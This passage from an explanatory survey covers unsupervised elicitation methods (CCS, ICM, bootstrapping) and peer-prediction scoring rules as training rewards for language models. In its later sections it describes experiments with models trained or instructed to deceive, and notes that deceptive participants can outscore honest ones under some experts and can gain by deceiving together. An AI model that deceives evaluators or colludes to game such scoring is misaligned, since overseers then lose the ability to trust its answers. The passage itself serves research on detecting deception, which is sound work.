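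Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when asked directly, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80 percent. This suggests that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong. However, correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers.

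### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features in a model would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, by any rule at all. A probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has a loss of

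$$\bigl[h-(1-(1-h))\bigr]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0 .$$

The rule could be "the correct answer is yes", "most people would answer yes" or "the question mentions a famous city". All three have the same loss, just as every answer in a coordination game is an equilibrium.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe can use only features that the activations represent in a suitable form, and the prominence of those features determines which ones it picks up. Experiments are needed to test whether truth is the most prominent.

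Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on positive and negative movie reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced a character named Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers point out that the probe may be detecting whether the last word of the text, "positive"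 or "negative", matches the word used for her opinion, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

A third test removed this shortcut. The examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying short texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where the prompt didn't give her answer, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer. They did well on other topics. But the texts to be judged ended with "Alice says" and a choice, so even a probe that tracked the truth could predict her wrong answer, because it was true that she would say it. The test is therefore weaker evidence than the movie review test that CCS misses the truth.

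The disagreement is partly about how many such features a model has. If it has only a few, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet requires representing what many different groups and characters believe. Those beliefs can be consistent too, so adding more rules of logic might not exclude them.

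The consistency loss may also matter less than the method's name suggests. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, reached 70.1 percent in the original experiments, only about one point below CCS. PCA also followed "Banana" and "Shed".

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) adds a stronger requirement, that each label should be predictable from all the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a set of labeled statements $D$ the score

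$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labeled statements}\bigr)-I(D).$$

Here $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its label (true or false), and $P$ is the probability the model gives that label after seeing the other labeled statements as examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both labeled true. $\alpha$, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

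Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few statements at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another statement and gives it the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search continues.

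The last step lets the search escape a poor start. It can also return to a statement and change its label. The search needs the rule against contradictions because labeling everything "true" makes each label easy to predict, much as a policy that answers "B" to every question earns the full majority-vote reward. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule on a task that involved comparing two replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example.

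The results were strong with the rule in place. The table compares models trained or prompted with ICM's labels to models given gold labels, and to CCS where the researchers tested it.

| Task | ICM | Gold labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

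People were right only about 60 percent of the time on the last of these tasks. On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM's labels led to 68.0 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 percent for human annotators' labels.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that gold labels had leaked into the method on TruthfulQA. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. If the model recognized one answer as clearly false, the rule could reveal the labels of all the other answers to that question. The TruthfulQA result is therefore weaker evidence against the worry about focal answers than it seems, even though the test consists of questions that many people get wrong. The other tasks did not have this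 problem.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that simpler methods worked nearly as well. One of them, bootstrapping, has the model label some statements, then gives it those labels as examples for labeling more. Combined with the rule against contradictions, bootstrapping recovered 83 to 100 percent of the improvement that gold labels gave when used as examples in a prompt. Even random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent, probably because they showed the model what the task was. ICM was hard to reproduce. When comparing replies, its label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before ICM had finished a batch of 256.

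### When a false rule fits together

A set of wrong labels can also be consistent and mutually predictable. For example, a search that treats each country's most famous city as its capital would accept Sydney, Istanbul and Rio de Janeiro and reject Canberra, Ankara and Brasília. These labels give each country only one capital, so they don't contradict each other, and a model that has learned the pattern can predict each label from the rest.

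Whether this set beats the correct one depends on the model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyze a close relative of ICM's score, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.70 and "Canberra" with probability 0.30. If it gets the other two capitals right 95 percent of the time after answering "Canberra", the fully correct set has probability

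$$0.30\times0.95=0.285 .$$

If "Sydney" is a weak predictor of the other answers, the remaining 0.70 might divide equally among the four combinations of right and wrong answers, giving each 0.175. The correct set is then the most coherent, even though "Sydney" would win a vote on the first question. But if "Sydney" leads to "Istanbul" and "Rio de Janeiro" 90 percent of the time, that set has probability 0.63 and is the most coherent by a wide margin.

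So coherence can correct an isolated mistake that a majority vote would reward, but it favors mistakes that follow a common rule. Those mistakes also do the most damage in training.

Qiu and colleagues prove that their approach has the best worst-case guarantee of its kind when the model's probabilities closely match the process that generates correct answers. The theorem covers training that also uses some gold labels, and they offer a conjecture about when it extends to training without any. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture helps much with a question on which the model has learned a popular error, because the model's probabilities there don't match the correct answers.

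Wen and colleagues showed how strongly ICM depends on what the model already finds salient. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The task was deliberately impossible because nothing in the instructions pointed to the sun. The failure therefore doesn't show that ICM would miss a truth the model knows. Testing that requires a task where the model can find the truth but something else competes with it.

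### Endorsement, punctuation and tense

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B grade-school math problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and tested whether various methods could identify the correct one. They added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt included the words "a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. In another, the solution had extra exclamation points and other punctuation. In the third, it was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

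The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation and within 2 points with a changed tense. The methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping. The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapping produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that endorsement did the most harm because it was the most salient feature. This is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so their evidence for the explanation is the same drop it is meant to explain. Endorsement also differs from punctuation in that a professor's answer is normally good evidence, and someone who couldn't solve the problem would be sensible to follow it. Here the professor's answer was no better than a coin toss, but the model could not have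 inferred that from a single prompt.

The researchers also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, chosen so that accuracy was unrelated to whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing. Every method's labels matched stance better than accuracy when the prompt was about political stance, and nearly every method's labels still did when the prompt was about factual correctness. This may be partly because a model can usually recognize stance from the wording, whereas checking a fact requires knowledge that a small model may lack. Even so, a developer who used these labels as a reward for accuracy would mostly be rewarding a political position.

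A similar problem occurred when the task was to label whether online comments were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

Another experiment mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions, but most of the methods tested were about as confident about one as the other. A summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Labels based on political leaning are easy to predict from one another, so the method converged on them.

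### Ensembles and easy labeled tasks

If a single probe finds the wrong feature, a combination of many might still include the right one. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes in two ways. The first combined them by agreement, adding one probe at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the current combination on more than half of the examples. The second gave more weight to probes that did well at deciding which of two numbers is larger, an easy task with gold labels.

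Only combinations of PCA probes mostly avoided picking up political stance when the target was accuracy. On the online comments, they didn't avoid picking up toxicity, and bootstrapping did better. A developer without gold labels would have no reliable way to tell in advance which method suited which task. Probes that all detect the same irrelevant feature will also agree with one another.

The easy task was more useful for detecting malicious computer commands. A method's score was how often it ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50 percent. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, as is likely in practice, a probe trained only on comparing numbers scored 87 percent with Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 75 percent. The same probe scored only 67 percent with the smaller Llama model. Training a probe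 on the easy task and the CCS loss together did not reliably solve the problem of salient features either.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to remove such features from the activations. The method groups similar pairs of texts and subtracts each group's average separately, so that a feature shared by a whole group drops out. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the math problems with a professor's endorsement, but it made little difference to CCS or PCA.

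### From labels to rewards

These tests show which labels a method selects, and therefore which answers a reward based on those labels would favor. Most don't show how training on that reward would change a policy. CCS leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models. Their results support the claim that consensus can follow a salient feature instead of the truth, but not the stronger claim that training makes the problem worse.

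The models in their study also had to judge each statement immediately. In majority-vote training, a model usually works through a problem before answering, so it might solve the problem and disregard the professor. But a false endorsement in the prompt would be shared by all the rollouts and would pull them in the same direction.

Wen and colleagues did use ICM's labels to train a policy. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies labeled by ICM, then used it for reinforcement learning on a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with labels from people. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. This is good evidence that coherent labels can provide a useful reward, though nobody had planted a misleading feature in the data. The reward model was also fixed during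 training, so the policy could not change the standard by changing its answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues did let the standard change, by repeatedly training models on labels that the updated models had produced. With about 2,000 examples, this worked nearly as well as training on gold labels. With about 30,000, gold labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods improved less, and some collapsed to 50 to 55 percent accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating the labels only once prevented the collapse but gave no further improvement.

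None of these studies combined a planted feature with majority-vote training. A suitable experiment would add an answer attributed to a professor, wrong about half the time, to each math problem, then train one copy of a model on majority votes and another on gold labels. Training on gold labels should teach the model to ignore the professor's answers. If the model trained on majority votes matched them more often as training went on, the reward would have reinforced reliance on a salient but unreliable cue. Testing both models without the professor's answers would show whether this reliance had also made the model worse at solving the problems.

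## Scoring rules that pay less for the expected answer

If a payment rule counts all matches equally, someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra earns more by saying Sydney when most people believe it is Sydney. Economists have designed rules that pay that person to say Canberra instead, by comparing how common an answer is with how common people expected it to be.

In the Australian example, suppose the people who say Sydney expect 10 percent of the group to say Canberra, and the people who say Canberra expect 30 percent. These expectations would be reasonable if everyone believed that either Sydney is the capital and everybody will say Sydney, or Canberra is the capital and only the 30 percent who have learned this will say Canberra. Those who have learned that it is Canberra expect 30 percent to say so. The others think there is a one-in-three chance that they are wrong,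 so they expect a third of 30 percent, or 10 percent.

Someone who had not yet formed a view would expect a share $q$ to say Canberra, where

$$q = 0.30\,q + 0.10\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 0.125 .$$

### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original peer prediction method in 2005. It assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations and that the organizer knows them. Kong and colleagues set out the version for two answers:

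1. Each player reports an answer.
2. The organizer turns the report into a forecast of what another player will say. "Canberra" becomes a forecast that the other player will say Canberra with probability 0.30, and "Sydney" becomes a forecast of 0.10.
3. The organizer picks another player at random and scores the forecast against that player's report.

The score must be a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster scores highest on average by stating the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score. If $f$ is the forecast probability that the other player says Canberra, the score is $1-2(1-f)^2$ if they say Canberra and $1-2f^2$ if they say Sydney.

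| Report | Other player says Canberra | Other player says Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Sydney | −0.62 | 0.98 |

The woman who knows the answer expects a 30 percent chance that the other player will say Canberra. Saying Canberra earns her $0.3\times0.02+0.7\times0.82=0.58$ on average, and saying Sydney earns her 0.50. Someone who believes the answer is Sydney expects to earn 0.82 for saying Sydney and 0.74 for saying Canberra. Both expect to earn more by answering honestly, because the rule scores each answer as a forecast, and the honest answer is the forecast they believe.

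In general, honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if people have the same starting expectations, draw the same conclusions from the same information, and change their forecasts when their information changes. Lehmann doubts that an organizer would often know these starting expectations.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a rule that lets the organizer learn the expectations from the players. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how the whole group will answer. Most of the reward comes from the information score of the chosen answer,

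$$\log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}} .$$

For Canberra, the geometric mean of the predictions is $0.10^{0.7}\times0.30^{0.3}\approx0.139$, so the score is $\log(0.30/0.139)\approx+0.77$. For Sydney, the mean is $0.90^{0.7}\times0.70^{0.3}\approx0.835$, so the score is $\log(0.70/0.835)\approx-0.18$. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than people predicted. A further payment rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to predict honestly.

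People who believe the answer is Sydney see a loss of 0.18 as possible, but they think it more likely that everyone will say Sydney, which would give them a score of $\log(1/0.9)\approx+0.11$. Averaged over both possibilities, they expect about +0.01. Saying Canberra would be very risky for them, because an answer that almost nobody else gives gets a large negative score.

The rule works because people treat their own view as evidence about other people's views. Those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect theirs to be the answer whose popularity the group underestimates.

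Prelec's proof assumes that people start with the same expectations and, strictly, that there are infinitely many of them. Kong and colleagues note that under these assumptions, honesty gives each person the highest expected information score of any equilibrium, though other equilibria may tie with it. Later versions of the truth serum need only two or three people. In most experiments with the truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty was in their interest without explaining the rule, so Lehmann concludes that the experiments mainly tested the effect of that claim.

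The proof concerns honesty, which isn't the same as accuracy. A person who honestly believes that the capital is Sydney should still say Sydney.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The same two questions can be used to choose an answer instead of to pay people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose selecting the answer that is more popular than people predict. In the Australian example, the average prediction for Canberra is

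$$0.7\times10\%+0.3\times30\%=16\% .$$

The actual share is 30 percent, so Canberra wins with less than a third of the votes.

This can find the truth because of how people make their predictions. Each person averages the share that Canberra would get if it were the capital (30 percent) with the share it would get if it weren't (zero). As long as somebody is unsure, the average prediction falls between these two figures, so the actual share is above the average prediction if Canberra is the capital and below it otherwise.

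This argument holds only if the correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were false, and if people have both possibilities in mind. Prelec and colleagues show that, under assumptions of this kind, their rule gives the best answer, while choosing the most popular answer or the one given with the most confidence can fail.

The rule can also fail if the majority has considered and rejected the minority's answer. Suppose the people who say Sydney regard Canberra as a common mistake and expect 40 percent to make it. The average prediction rises to 37 percent, which is above the actual 30 percent, so the rule selects Sydney.

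One of the researchers' tests asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which many people wrongly believe. PsyPost explains that even those who knew the correct answer expected most others to say yes, so "no" was more common than almost anyone predicted. According to MIT, the rule made 22.2 percent fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

### Dividing by how common an answer is

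The peer truth serum does not ask for predictions. It pays for a match, as output agreement does, but divides the payment by how common the answer is elsewhere. If player $i$ reports $x_i$ and a randomly chosen peer reports $x_p$, the reward is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathbf 1[x_i=x_p]}{R(x_i)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the frequency of answer $x$ in reports on similar questions. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, gives the example of people who measure air pollution at different places. If most places report "low", a match on "low" earns little and a match on "very high" earns a lot.

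Suppose $R$ is 0.125 for Canberra and 0.875 for Sydney. The woman who knows the answer expects a reward of $0.30/0.125=2.4$ for saying Canberra and $0.70/0.875=0.8$ for saying Sydney. Someone who believes the answer is Sydney expects about 1.03 for saying Sydney and 0.8 for saying Canberra, so both again expect a higher reward for answering honestly.

This works for any value of $R(\text{Canberra})$ between 0.10 and 0.30, the two groups' expectations. Above 0.30, she goes back to saying Sydney. Below 0.10, even people who believe the answer is Sydney earn more by saying Canberra. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) assumes shared starting expectations and a limit on how people revise them after making an observation. It proves that, for a particular limit, only this rule and rescaled versions of it work.

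With two possible answers, a policy trained on the graded reward divided by $R$ would move toward whichever answer was more common than $R$. A model that said "Canberra" in 30 percent of rollouts would move toward "Canberra" if $R$ were 0.125, but toward "Sydney" under the ordinary graded reward.

The right $R$ is hard to find. If a developer calculated it from rollouts on the same question, each answer's expected reward would be its share divided by its share, which is 1 for every answer, so the model would learn nothing. Frequencies from other questions would help against a model that answers "B" to everything, because "B" would then be common everywhere and a match on it would get little reward. They would not help much with the Australia question, because "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both rare as answers to questions about other countries, and dividing by their frequencies would not correct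 for Sydney's fame.

### Why everyone can still say Sydney

Making honesty an equilibrium does not remove the other equilibria. Under peer prediction, if everyone else says Sydney, saying Sydney earns 0.98 and saying Canberra earns 0.82, so nobody has a reason to switch. Everyone also earns more than the 0.82 or 0.58 they would expect if all were honest. The peer truth serum can be even worse if the organizer fixes $R$ in advance. If everyone says Canberra whatever they believe, each player earns $1/0.125=8$, compared with an average of 1.2 for honesty.

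Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why such equilibria persist. If the other players' reports don't depend on what those players know, a player's own knowledge doesn't help predict the reports, so the rule can't reward the player for using it.

Kong and colleagues try to make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium, which they call making it "focal". Schelling used the word for the option that stands out, which need not be the one that pays most. They consider questions with two possible answers and first work out every equilibrium of peer prediction. They then choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium where reports depend on what people know. Finally, they change the payments to use the reports of all the other players instead of one, so that honesty also pays more than the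 uninformative equilibria.

Using everyone's reports can help, because the rule can then fine a player whenever all the others give the same report. The player can't avoid the fine by changing their own report, so it doesn't affect their incentive to be honest. But if everyone says "Sydney", they all pay the fine, while honest players in a large group with mixed opinions would rarely pay it.

The organizer still has to know the group's starting expectations, and one answer must be more common than the other at the start. People also have to recognize that honesty pays most. In one version of the candy experiment, honesty paid more than three times as much as making the same claim, yet no group settled on it.

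### Comparing answers across many questions

Other rules use several questions to estimate how often two people would agree by chance. Shnayder and colleagues published a rule of this kind in 2016. For each question that both people answer, it pays

$$\mathbf 1[\text{the two reports match}]-\sum_s F_i(s)\,F_{i'}(s),$$

where $F_i(s)$ is how often player $i$ gives answer $s$ on separate questions. The sum is the chance that two reports would match if they were about different questions.

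Suppose two judges mark many answers as correct or incorrect. Each marks 60 percent as correct, and they agree on 80 percent. Their chance agreement is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, so each earns an average of $0.80-0.52=0.28$ per answer. The table compares this with other strategies they could both use.

| Strategy of both judges | Agreement | Chance agreement | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
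| Always say "correct" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Grade honestly, but swap the two labels | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Say "correct" if the answer is longer than most | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unlike any single-question match rule, the rule removes the reward for always giving the same report. Swapped labels still score the same as true ones, because the calculation uses only the pattern of reports, not what the words mean. Kong and colleagues point out the same kind of tie in an earlier rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh. The tie is mostly harmless, since two judges would need to swap labels together without discussing it, and a few gold labels would reveal the swap. Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity about which side of its probe means "true".

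The last row shows a more serious problem, the one Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raise. The proofs for these rules assume that each person has only one piece of information about each item. A student who grades an essay can also see its length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes. These features take almost no effort to notice, and all the graders see the same ones, so they are a better basis for agreement than quality.

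Their proof covers any rule that can be used without knowing how people's information is distributed. Such a rule does not distinguish between two kinds of information that people could report honestly in equilibrium. If one kind pays more, the organizer may want the one that pays less, and the group then does better by reporting the wrong thing. If both pay the same, even a small effort to read the essay makes the shortcut better for everyone.

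The theorem does not cover the method by Kong and colleagues, because their organizer knows the distribution. A developer training language models would need to know in advance how often models say "correct" for the right reasons when their peers do.

### Checking some answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest checking a random share of reports against a trusted grader and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Let $c$ be the cost of reading an essay properly, and $d$ how much more an honest report earns than the best shortcut when it is checked. Honest work is worthwhile if the chance of a check is at least $c/d$. With a cost of 0.10 and a difference of 0.40, the organizer has to check a quarter of the reports.

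They prove that adding peer payments to the unchecked reports doesn't reduce the number of checks needed under any of the rules they examine. The rewards in the table show why. If both judges use length, a judge who switches to honest grading loses a reward of 0.50 on every unchecked answer, because honest grades match the other judge's no more often than chance. The organizer would have to check about 67 percent of the reports to make switching worthwhile, or about 52 percent just for two honest judges to earn more than two who use length.

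This result doesn't transfer directly to training. People who grade essays already know how and only need a reason to make the effort, whereas a model also learns from the reward. A fixed reward for every rollout on a question has no effect on the model. The method would therefore amount to training on a smaller set of gold labels, and the developer would gain nothing from the unlabeled questions.

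### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to whole written responses, including the reasoning. Several models answer a question, and a separate and usually much weaker model, called the expert, calculates the scores:

1. The expert calculates how probable one participant's response is.
2. It reads another participant's response and calculates the probability again.
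3. The participant whose response it read earns the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
4. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the results.

For participant $s$, with response $A_s$, the total over the other responses $A_t$ and the experts $j$ is

$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j \log\frac{P_j(A_t\mid A_s)}{P_j(A_t)} .$$

A response can score well without matching the majority. Consider an ideal expert who knew the expectations in the Australian example. Reading "Canberra" would raise its probability that another participant says Canberra from 0.125 to 0.30, and lower the probability of Sydney from 0.875 to 0.70. With 30 percent of participants saying Canberra, the average score for "Canberra" is

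$$0.3\log\frac{0.30}{0.125}+0.7\log\frac{0.70}{0.875}\approx+0.11 .$$

The average score for "Sydney" is about −0.05, but this depends on the expert knowing that people who say "Canberra" know more about how the group will answer. A weak model may well lack this information.

If all the participants and experts share the same starting expectations, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Under a new theorem by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, honesty is approximately an equilibrium without this assumption if the pools of participants and experts are large and their expectations come from the same population. Neither theorem rules out a group of participants gaining by deceiving together.

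For the training experiment, the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters. The researchers trained the less truthful model on 120,000 pairs of responses to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. This restored most of its lost accuracy without gold labels.

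They compared this with asking a model to judge the responses directly. Training on the peer prediction scores worked better than training on the judgments of either SmolLM-135M or a model with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests of whether scores could identify deceptive responses, direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times as large as the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times as large. They argue this is because an expert who can solve the problem alone gains little from reading another response, while a weak expert relies on it, so a misleading response harms the weak expert's prediction more.

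Three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest, so the scores may simply have favored the majority. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families and still found that weak experts did well. But in another test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive responses scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. This happened less with a much smaller expert, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

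The evidence is weaker for models that make honest mistakes than for models instructed to deceive. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so how they compare matters more than how large they are. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A developer with a model that size would do better to ask it directly.

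The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about capital cities fall under general knowledge, where many people and models may share the same wrong association.

### Judges that score one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a multi-question rule to improve a panel of judges. One model answers questions, and three others say whether each answer is correct. An algorithm then adjusts the probability that each judge will say "correct", without changing the models' parameters.

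To pay a pair of judges, the method divides a set of answers into two batches and counts the four combinations of verdicts in each. Suppose that in a batch of ten, both say "correct" five times, both say "incorrect" three times, and they disagree once in each direction. The determinant of this table of counts is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=5\times3-1\times1=14 .$$

The reward is the product of the determinants for the two batches, or $14\times14=196$ if both look like this. A judge that always says "correct" leaves a row of zeros, so the determinant and the reward are zero. If one judge swaps the labels, each determinant becomes −14 and the product is still 196. Chen and colleagues prove that no strategy earns a higher expected reward than honesty, whatever the other judges do, though swapping the labels can earn the same.

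The table compares the adjusted judges' vote with the best of four other methods and with the most accurate judge before adjustment. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Test | Best judge alone | Best other method | Adjusted judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

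On the ARC tests and MMLU, scores improve on the best single judge, but by less than they improve on the best other method. Even the best score on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

Much of the gain came from the weaker judges. On ARC-Challenge, the three judges started at 83, 57 and 60 percent and all finished between 85 and 86 percent. A rule that rewarded the judges only for agreeing might also have pulled the weaker two toward the strongest. Chen and colleagues did not run that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that the determinant caused the gain. Their theory of how the judges learn also assumes that the judges start close to honest reporting.

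### "Surprisingly likely" responses

Goel adapts the peer truth serum to a single model. The reward for a response $r$ to a question $q$ becomes

$$\tau(r,q)=\frac{P(r\mid q)}{P(r\mid\text{"?"})},$$

where the denominator is the probability that the model gives the response after nothing but a question mark. Goel illustrates the idea with the city where the Dutch government has its headquarters. Amsterdam is a likely answer to many questions about Dutch cities, so its score is reduced more than that of the correct answer, The Hague.

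The method chose among the listed answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Choosing the answer with the highest $\tau$ instead of the most probable one raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, from 34 percent to 58 percent. The change corrected the answers to 313 of the 817 questions and introduced errors on 120 others.

Much of this gain may have come from correcting for answer length rather than from surprise. Choosing the most probable answer favors short ones, and adjusting for length alone raised accuracy to 54 percent. But the adjustment did not help the older GPT-2 XL, which scored 36 percent with or without it and 52 percent with $\tau$, so surprise probably also contributed.

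The results were also mixed across categories. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 33 to 73 percent on common misconceptions, but fell from 86 to 29 percent on questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?", where the obvious answer is right. It also fell from 75 to 8 percent on questions about misinformation. On many of the questions where the method did worse, the correct response was "I have no comment", which is about equally likely after any question.

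A rule that avoids the typical answer has an advantage on TruthfulQA, because the benchmark's writers looked for questions that models would get wrong. Goel therefore tried the rule on two tests of everyday reasoning that weren't written this way, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. These experiments only selected from existing answers, and no model was trained with $\tau$ as a reward. A policy trained to maximize $\tau$ could produce responses that are extremely rare after a question mark.

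### When participants share training data

These rules assume that respondents start with the same expectations about a question. Lehmann notes that people in real surveys often start with very different ones. Language models may satisfy the assumption better, because models that have learned from much the same text probably have more similar expectations.

The same overlap undermines another assumption, that participants' reports are related only through the truth. Running models separately doesn't make their errors independent, and models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that their judges satisfy the assumption because each runs separately.

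The multi-question rule can reward judges more for making the same mistakes. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two judges each grade 80 percent of answers accurately, making errors equally often on correct and incorrect answers. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 percent of answers. The rule subtracts the 50 percent agreement expected by chance, so each judge receives 0.18. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and each receives 0.50. The second pair is no more accurate or honest than the first, but its reward is almost three times as large. Like the length of an essay, a shared misconception is a signal that all the judges can see, so training on this reward could strengthen it.

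Rules based on surprise also need some participants to know the answer and the others to underestimate how many do. Rollouts from one model may not divide this way. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in 30 percent of rollouts and another city in the rest, and every rollout predicts those shares correctly. Both answers then have an information score of zero, so the rule can't favor either. If no model on a panel gives the correct answer, that answer can't be surprisingly popular.

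The surprisingly popular rule could still recover some of a panel's correct answers if the correct minority predicted the majority's mistake and the majority did not anticipate the correct answers. To test this directly, researchers could ask models from several developers for both an answer and a prediction of the panel's answers, on questions that the majority is known to get wrong. The three studies of language models did not collect such predictions.

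## Effects on variety and honesty

A reward for agreement can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the answers it favors are good. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer but several valid methods, and a request for a metaphor about time has many good answers. A vote on the metaphors would reward the most common one and treat the others as mistakes. Language models already tend to give similar answers to such requests, though researchers disagree about how similar the answers are.

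### How alike open-ended answers are

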